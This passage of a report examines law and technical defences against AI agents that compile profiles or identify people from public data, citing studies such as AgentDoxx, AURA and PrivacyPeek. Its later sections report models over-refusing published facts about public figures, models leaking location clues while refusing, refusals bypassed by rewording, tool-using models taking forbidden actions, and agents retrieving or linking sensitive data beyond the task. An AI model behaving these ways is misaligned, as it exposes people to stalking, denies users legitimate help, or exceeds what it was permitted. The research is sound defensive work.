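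Courts disagree about how long the exception lasts. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency may keep a record that was relevant when it was made. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the FBI had to delete a 2004 memo about the website Antiwar.com because the memo was no longer relevant to any investigation.

People challenging monitoring under the First Amendment must first show that it has harmed them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over US Army files on civilian protesters. The Army had compiled many of the files from newspapers and public meetings. The plaintiffs said the files discouraged them from speaking, but five of the nine justices wanted evidence of a more specific harm.

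Three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers are now trying to meet that requirement. EFF, a digital-rights group, filed the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) on their behalf. It alleges that the State Department and DHS use AI and other automated tools to scan noncitizens' posts for views the government dislikes. The U.S. government (2026) responds that the order the unions want would interfere with the administration of immigration law.

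EFF reports that union members changed what they posted and avoided being publicly identified with their unions. One member did not report a claim for unpaid wages. These accounts come from one side of a lawsuit and do not show how common such reactions are. But a union that finds it harder to recruit has a more concrete complaint than the protesters in *Laird*.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions could sue, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. This was a preliminary question, and he has not yet decided whether the government's social media monitoring is illegal. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls the ruling a win for free speech.

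Academics have got further with a case about deportation. A trial in July 2025 examined the government's treatment of noncitizens who had expressed pro-Palestinian views. In January 2026 the judge declared the deportation policy unconstitutional, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the academics, says an appeals court suspended the part of the order that would have helped members of two academic associations challenge changes to their immigration status. In August the institute asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling, according to its *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*.

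In July 2026, another court suspended a policy that threatened the immigration status of foreign researchers who study social media, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. Both rulings limit how the government may punish speech, but it could obey them and still collect and store the posts.

### Published data under European law

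The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even after someone has published it. Britain has kept a similar law since leaving the EU. An organisation that collects public posts needs one of six legal bases, such as consent. Asking thousands of strangers for consent is impractical, so companies usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they need the data and that their interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

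Stricter rules cover sensitive subjects, including health, politics, religion, sexuality and trade union membership. An exception applies to facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets it narrowly. In 2024 the court ruled that a man's mention of his homosexuality at a public event did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexuality.

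The same court ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, as a spouse's name may reveal someone's sexuality. The ruling deals with the mosaic effect more directly than any US ruling. If a European employer's agent inferred from a room booking and some race results that Ruth, the nurse, was organising a union, the inference would probably count as sensitive data, even though neither page mentions a union.

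Organisations must also tell people that they have collected their data, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined a company that had copied the details of more than six million people from public business registers but emailed only the 90,000 or so whose email addresses it had. More than 12,000 of those emailed objected. If the others had objected at the same rate, there would have been hundreds of thousands more objections. A court later ordered the regulator to reconsider the fine, but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business.

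European police work under separate data-protection rules, and courts have limited how police combine information. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind Britain, held in 2000 that public information can be part of someone's private life when the state systematically collects and stores it. In 2019 it ruled against British police who had kept records of a peaceful 94-year-old campaigner's attendance at public demonstrations. Germany's constitutional court held in 2023 that automated analysis of police data can add to the intrusion on privacy caused by collecting it, and struck down rules in two states that allowed such analysis too freely.

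### Clearview AI's fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them to police. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for this.

| Country | Year of first penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for not complying |
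| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million, under appeal |

The EU penalties total €95.7 million, but collecting them is difficult because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it. The privacy group noyb, which says the company has largely ignored the regulators, filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. A British tribunal cancelled the country's fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the British regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back to decide the remaining issues.

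In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law against collecting people's biometric data without consent. It agreed not to offer its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The settlement did not stop it from serving most government customers, including ICE.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security camera footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover an agent that compiles written posts, works out where a photograph was taken or looks for pictures of one named person, although the GDPR may restrict these activities.

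### National-security exemptions

EU countries have kept control of national security, so the GDPR does not cover the work of their intelligence agencies. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, but each country writes its own detailed rules.

British intelligence agencies normally need a warrant from a minister and approval from a senior judge to keep a bulk personal dataset, in which most of the people are of no interest to them. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created an easier route for datasets where people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". A judge can approve a category of such datasets for a year, and the agency can then add new ones that fit the category without returning to the judge.

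To decide whether a dataset qualifies, the agency considers how far the people in it made the facts public themselves, how widely known the facts are and whether an editor controlled their publication. An archive of newspaper articles would qualify much more easily than a copy of millions of personal posts. Assessing each dataset separately also misses what can be learned by combining them. An archive of local sports results and a list of public room bookings might each qualify, even though together they helped to expose Ruth.

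US agencies hardly need an exemption for public data, because a 1981 presidential order lets them collect publicly available information about Americans under rules the attorney general approves.

### One agent and five users

An agent could take a person's name, gather their public posts, buy a month of their phone's location data and write a profile of their politics, health and habits. Whether this is legal depends mostly on who uses the agent.

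| User | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Stalker | Stalking is a crime, but a private file alone may not be | Stalking laws apply; data-protection law may not |
| Company | Mostly legal, with exceptions for some uses and states | Needs a legal basis, and usually consent for politics and health |
| Journalist | Strong constitutional protection | Broad exemptions for work in the public interest |
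| Police force | Can read posts without a warrant; bought locations are disputed | Needs legal authority and a necessary purpose |
| Intelligence agency | Allowed under internal rules | Depends on each country's security laws |

The law offers little protection against the stalker until he acts. US federal law requires a course of conduct that causes, or could be expected to cause, fear or serious distress. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but he would lose that exemption if he posted the profile online. British law is more useful because it lists monitoring someone's internet use as an example of behaviour associated with stalking.

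A company that sells profiles of job applicants to American employers must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires the applicant's permission and a way to dispute mistakes. An employer that runs the agent itself can largely avoid these rules. Employers had good reason to hire a specialist when background checks took hours of skilled work, but a cheap agent removes that reason. American employers still may not spy on union organising, so a manager who compiled a file like Ruth's would probably be breaking labour law.

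A British journalist must reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest. In 2001 the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call but had played no part in recording it. A reporter who buys leaked records, as Bellingcat did on Russia's data market, would be in a weaker position.

Police in Britain can generally look at a public profile once without authorisation, but official guidance says that repeated secret checks may count as surveillance and require it. US constitutional law has no such rule for public posts. In both systems, intelligence agencies have the most freedom, and the people whose profiles they view are least likely to find out.

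### Arguments over stricter rules

The main argument for restricting the collection of public data is that the old rules relied on practical obscurity, the difficulty of finding and combining scattered information, which cheap agents reduce. Agencies can also buy data that they would need a judge's permission to demand. People who do not know that someone is keeping a file on them need rules that apply before it is compiled.

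Opponents of the surveillance bill in Congress say it would slow important investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that agencies with good evidence of a threat could get a warrant, and that the bill has exceptions for emergencies. It also cites a government oversight board, which found in 2023 that agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as Section 702 surveillance as a whole.

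The reply works better for known suspects than for unknown ones. Before they went to Google, the police in *Chatrie* had camera footage of a robber but no name, so they could not have shown probable cause against any particular person. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised the possible compromise of requiring probable cause that everyone in the area would provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. Laperruque and Ringrose warn that police could use this standard to identify everyone at a protest where a crime took place.

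Another objection to limiting US agencies' data purchases is that rivals would gain an advantage, because foreign intelligence services could still buy data that the agencies could not. This is a better argument for restricting data brokers than for leaving agency purchases unrestricted. A 2024 US law already bars brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. The proposed limits on purchases mainly protect Americans and people in the United States, so US agencies could still buy data on most foreigners abroad.

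Broad rules can also restrict harmless uses of public data. In 2025, a court in Alberta, Canada, rejected most of Clearview's objections to an order against it. But the court found that the province's privacy law violated freedom of expression because it required consent for nearly all collection of personal information from the web, including by ordinary search engines.

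## Tests of defences: what reduces the risk

Laws mostly punish people after they have compiled a profile, and only if someone finds out. Technical defences are meant to make the profile harder to compile. They can be applied to text and pictures before publication, to the model, to the agent's searches, or to the platforms and databases that hold the data. To measure a defence, researchers need an attack that often succeeds without it and the correct answers to check the attack's results against.

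### Interviews with known answers

In 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI use without the interviewees' names, so there is no answer key for checking an identification. For *AgentDoxx*, Jianing Wen and Tianshi Li ran an agent on all the transcripts to try to identify the interviewees. It gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of those cases it had only found the dataset itself. After repeated runs, 43 transcripts (3.4 per cent) still led to the same person. This consistency suggests that the matches are correct but does not prove it.

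Wen and Li therefore built 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. These people had all introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and had linked to pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote an artificial interview for each person about using AI at work. The model was told to hint at identifying details instead of stating them, and reviewers removed any names that remained. Thirty people who read a mix of real and artificial interviews could not tell them apart.

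The researchers then tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and web search access. Agents with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers blocked results from the original forum. The five strongest combinations named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of interviews. Two of the five used open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which can run without a company's safeguards.

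These rates are weak evidence about people who avoid publicity, because everyone in the sample had chosen to appear in public. Journalists, filmmakers, executives, professors and actors made up 57 per cent of it. The results also varied by occupation. On average, the configurations found 51 per cent of the professors but 6 per cent of the actors, counting only confident answers. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer and publications together identify one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits.

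### What search adds to memory

Four of the models were tested both with and without web search. Without it, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash named the right person in 15 to 28 per cent of interviews, and GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, did so in 3 per cent.

A model with search may also rely on memory, so Wen and Li checked whether the right name appeared first in a model's queries or in its search results. Kimi K3 identified 22 per cent of the 822 people after searching for a name that no result had yet shown it. It identified another 19 per cent after the name had appeared in the results. When the researchers turned search off, Kimi K3 still identified 81 per cent of the first group but only 25 per cent of the second. Removing pages from the web would therefore still leave this model able to identify roughly half of the people it identified with search.

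The two Gemini models relied much more on search. Across all configurations with search, models that retrieved the right name gave it 91 per cent of the time, but no configuration retrieved it for more than 53 per cent of interviews. Keeping a name out of search results would therefore protect people from most models that do not already remember them. Models probably do not remember most people who have published little, since Claude Fable 5.2 did badly at naming unfamiliar authors from memory.

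### Masking, redaction and false details

The researchers tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 configurations had identified the interviewee. The rates in this table therefore apply to people already known to be identifiable, not to all 822.

| Defence | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
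| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrasing passages a model marks as risky | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Deleting those passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

Masking, the usual way to protect people when releasing text, did little to prevent identification. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 per cent of the masked interviews, and Kimi K3 alone reached that rate. Masking programs search for names and dates, but a person's job, a project and a time span can together identify them without either.

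False details halved the models' average accuracy, but at least one model could still identify 99 of the 143 interviews (69 per cent). Some models treated a false detail as a transcription error because it contradicted the rest of the interview.

This defence makes the text less useful to honest readers, who cannot tell which details are true. It may also direct suspicion at someone else. In the main test, when models had retrieved the right name but gave a different answer, 82 per cent of those answers named a specific wrong person.

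Deleting risky passages worked about as well and introduced no falsehoods. To find the passages, Wen and Li trained a small model on the searches and reasoning of agents that had identified people in other interviews. The test used the same agents as attackers, so the method may protect less well against a new agent.

### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

Anonymising an interview can remove what readers would learn from it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) measured both privacy and usefulness on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. An agent had already linked each interview to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Including matches to small groups probably explains why the set has more than 43 interviews.

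Their system, AURA, works in three steps.

1. A model with web search looks for details that could identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age, occupation and location.
2. Another model guesses these attributes from the text and rewrites it, repeating the process until it can no longer guess them or reaches a set limit. The passages that have changed are the risky ones.
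3. A model writes several replacements for those passages only. The system chooses the version that reveals least and uses the amount of lost meaning to break ties.

The researchers measured usefulness by pairing facts about each speaker's background with things the speaker had said, then checking how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. This table uses GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of their three attackers.

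| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 40 | 96% |
| One detailed request to a language model | 33 | 97% |
| One short request to a language model | 18 | 87% |
| Earlier anonymiser that guesses and rewrites | 12 | 66% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 | 76% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 | 10 | 59% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |

The detailed request probably did worse than the short one because it also told the model what to preserve. AURA's privacy advantage seems to come from its first step, since versions limited to the eight standard attributes left 9 to 14 speakers identifiable by the same attacker, about as many as the earlier anonymiser did. AURA's result of 7 comes from only 53 interviews, so the true identification rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25 per cent.

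Differential privacy is the only method in the table with a mathematical guarantee. In the version tested, the program replaces each word at random, and for any two original words *a* and *b* and any replacement *y*,

Pr(*a* becomes *y*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*b* becomes *y*)

A small ε means the replacement reveals little about the original. At ε = 10, one original word can still be 22,000 times as likely as another to produce a given replacement. That is a weak guarantee for a single word, yet readers could recover none of the information. At ε = 140, the guarantee is practically meaningless. AURA offers no guarantee, so a later model may identify people in text that is safe today.

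Anonymising a text can itself expose private information. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) points out that anyone who uses a company's model to anonymise a text must first send the company the original. This is certain to expose the text, while the identification it is meant to prevent might never happen. AURA also worked well with open models that a hospital or university could run on its own computers. But its first step searches the web, so the search company would still receive some of the details the method is meant to hide.

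### Altering photographs

A photographer can also try to mislead geolocation models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, change a picture slightly so that models place it somewhere else while people notice almost nothing. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to partly rebuild the photograph. At each step they adjust it to reduce

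(1 − similarity to a false location) + γ₁ × roughness + γ₂ × change in edges

GeoCLIP, a model that matches pictures with coordinates, supplies the similarity score. The other two terms, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂, keep the picture smooth and its outlines in place. The method needs no access to the model the attacker will use, because a picture that misleads GeoCLIP often misleads other models too.

The table shows results for pictures of homes with people in view, from the Californian photographs that Luo and colleagues collected.

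| Share placed | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, altered | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 19% | 2% | 18% | 3% |
| Within 25 km | 59% | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| Within 200 km | 89% | 74% | 99% | 86% |
| Within 750 km | 91% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The alteration hides the street much better than the city, and it hardly hides the country. (GPT-5's score in the last row rose because it answered more often.) The alteration would help someone who does not want strangers to find their home, but not someone who has to keep their city secret.

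Wang and colleagues state that their method moves predictions more than 2,500 km from the truth. Their results show a shift that large for only one of five models, on street views. This shift is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the images were altered. Its answers for the altered images were on average 1,880 km from the truth. For the pictures of homes, the average shift was 140 to 350 km.

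An attacker can also run altered photographs through a program that removes such changes. In a smaller test, this reduced GPT-5's average error in locating them from 194 to 50 km. Ordinary resizing and compression did not reduce the average error, although Claude Opus 4.5 then placed 10 per cent of the altered pictures within 1 km of the correct location, up from none.

Altering one picture took two minutes on a powerful graphics card. That is tolerable for someone posting a single photograph, but a social network that receives millions of pictures would need a great deal of computing power. The alteration would also mislead honest investigators. If a witness posted an altered video frame of an air strike, a journalist's model might place it in the wrong town, and the journalist might then dismiss genuine evidence.

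The researchers repainted houses, trees and plants in the pictures to hide which country they showed. Models still named the right country for 50 to 85 per cent of the Californian pictures for which they gave an answer. Repainting also means that the picture no longer shows what was there.

### Instructions and refusals

In *AgentDoxx*, the most effective defence was an instruction telling the model not to identify anyone. It cut average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, but its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest setting of GPT-5.6 Terra identified nobody, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half the speakers.

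An agent can also find a person's name and leave it out of its answer. The models withheld a name in 989 of 1,716 attempts, but in 37 per cent of those their searches had already retrieved the right one. Many of the answers described the person in detail. One replaced the name with a privacy notice, then gave the speaker's field, two employers and an unusual type of post, which would be enough for a reader to identify the speaker.

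The company or person running an agent writes its privacy instruction, so a stalker with an open model can leave it out. The instruction is more useful against accidental identification. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables that had one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 77 per cent of cases without being asked. Adding a privacy instruction cut this to 7 per cent and lowered task completion only from 97 to 92 per cent.

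The instruction reduced task completion more when the request named a person, as in a fraud check on one customer. Claude 4.5 completed 45 per cent of these tasks with the instruction, down from 99 per cent without it. But a model can protect privacy and still complete most of the tasks, as GPT-5 did. Its completion rate fell only from 87 to 82 per cent, and it linked the records in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude 4.5.

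Training a model to refuse has a similar drawback. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 declined some questions about who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. They do not report how often this happened. A model trained to refuse a stalker's request could also refuse a reporter trying to identify an official in a leaked photograph.

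A model that refuses a task may still do the harmful part of it. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to say where a photograph was taken in tests by Wang and colleagues, they still described clues to the location in more than 94 per cent of the refusals. The researchers could also get both models to answer every request by changing the wording.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may comply once it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests made in plain chat with matching requests to models that could call functions, such as retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the requests refused in chat led to a forbidden action when the model had tools. The model with the lowest rate rarely used its tools at all.

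Gupta and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 in finance, healthcare, education and law, so the figures may not apply to current OSINT agents. The two versions of each request also differed in wording, because the second mentioned the tools. Still, a company that measures refusals only in chat could seriously overestimate how safe its agent is.

Misuse is hard to detect when a user splits a task into requests that each resemble ordinary research, because only the combination reveals the purpose.

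### Limiting what an agent looks up

An agent may collect private facts that its task does not require. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 routine office tasks that did not require access to certain sensitive records. In one task, an agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole file, which included a home address and national identity number.

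The agents retrieved unnecessary sensitive data in 7 to 52 per cent of cases. Those that completed more tasks generally retrieved more of it, but not always. GPT-5.1 completed 86 per cent of the tasks and retrieved unnecessary sensitive data in 21 per cent of cases, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 completed about as many tasks and retrieved such data in 52 per cent.

A privacy instruction helped less here than in AgentDoxx. It lowered the rate from 48 to 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 21 to 12 per cent for GPT-5.1. For all five models tested with the instruction, the rate was still more than half of what it was without it. The agents worked with invented records instead of the open web, and newer models may behave better. But the setting resembles the records platform that ICE plans to buy from Pen-Link.

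Zhang and colleagues propose controlling access outside the model, for example with a database that returns only the fields a task needs, but they did not test this. It should reliably prevent the agent from revealing blocked fields, since it never receives them. But somebody must decide in advance which fields a task needs. This is easy when the task is to fetch two laboratory results, but an investigator often learns which fact matters only after finding it. A strict limit could have stopped the agent in the Marrowby example from checking ship positions.

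### Limits on platforms, brokers and official users

A forum can limit how many pages one visitor may download. None of the experiments with AgentDoxx or PrivacyPeek included such a limit. Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for each person, so they needed a copy of much of the forum. A download limit would probably make getting that copy slower and more expensive for anyone who does not already have one.

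The same limit would hardly affect an attacker with a single target. The agents in AgentDoxx needed at most ten searches per person, which looks like normal browsing. The limit would hinder honest users of bulk data more, including archives, search engines and researchers who study misinformation, such as Niu and colleagues.

Deleting records held by data brokers removes facts that people never chose to publish, such as a home address or a phone's movements. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to all registered brokers. The studies of text anonymisation do not show how much this helps, because their agents searched the open web and did not buy data. Deletion does not affect copies that customers have already bought, the person's own posts or the original public records. People may also have to disclose more about themselves so that a broker can identify the right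 file.

For official users, who have lawful access to much of this data, the main proposed defence is an audit log. There is good evidence that logs can reveal information missing from an agent's answers. Wen and Li found the retrieved names by reading logs of what the agents had looked up, and Zhang and colleagues found the unnecessary records the same way. Neither study tested whether a log deters officers from misusing a system or helps supervisors notice misuse.

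How much misuse a search log reveals depends on how many entries anyone reads. Suppose 500 investigators each make 20 searches a day through an assistant, and a reviewer checks a random 1 per cent of the 10,000 searches. An investigator who looks up a former partner five times would have about a 5 per cent chance of having at least one of those searches checked (1 − 0.99⁵). Checking every search that has no case number would probably catch more, but honest investigators would have to record a reason each time.

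The log is also sensitive, because it shows whom the agency suspects and may identify informants. That is a legitimate reason not to publish it in full, but an outside auditor could inspect it in confidence and publish how many searches had no valid reason.
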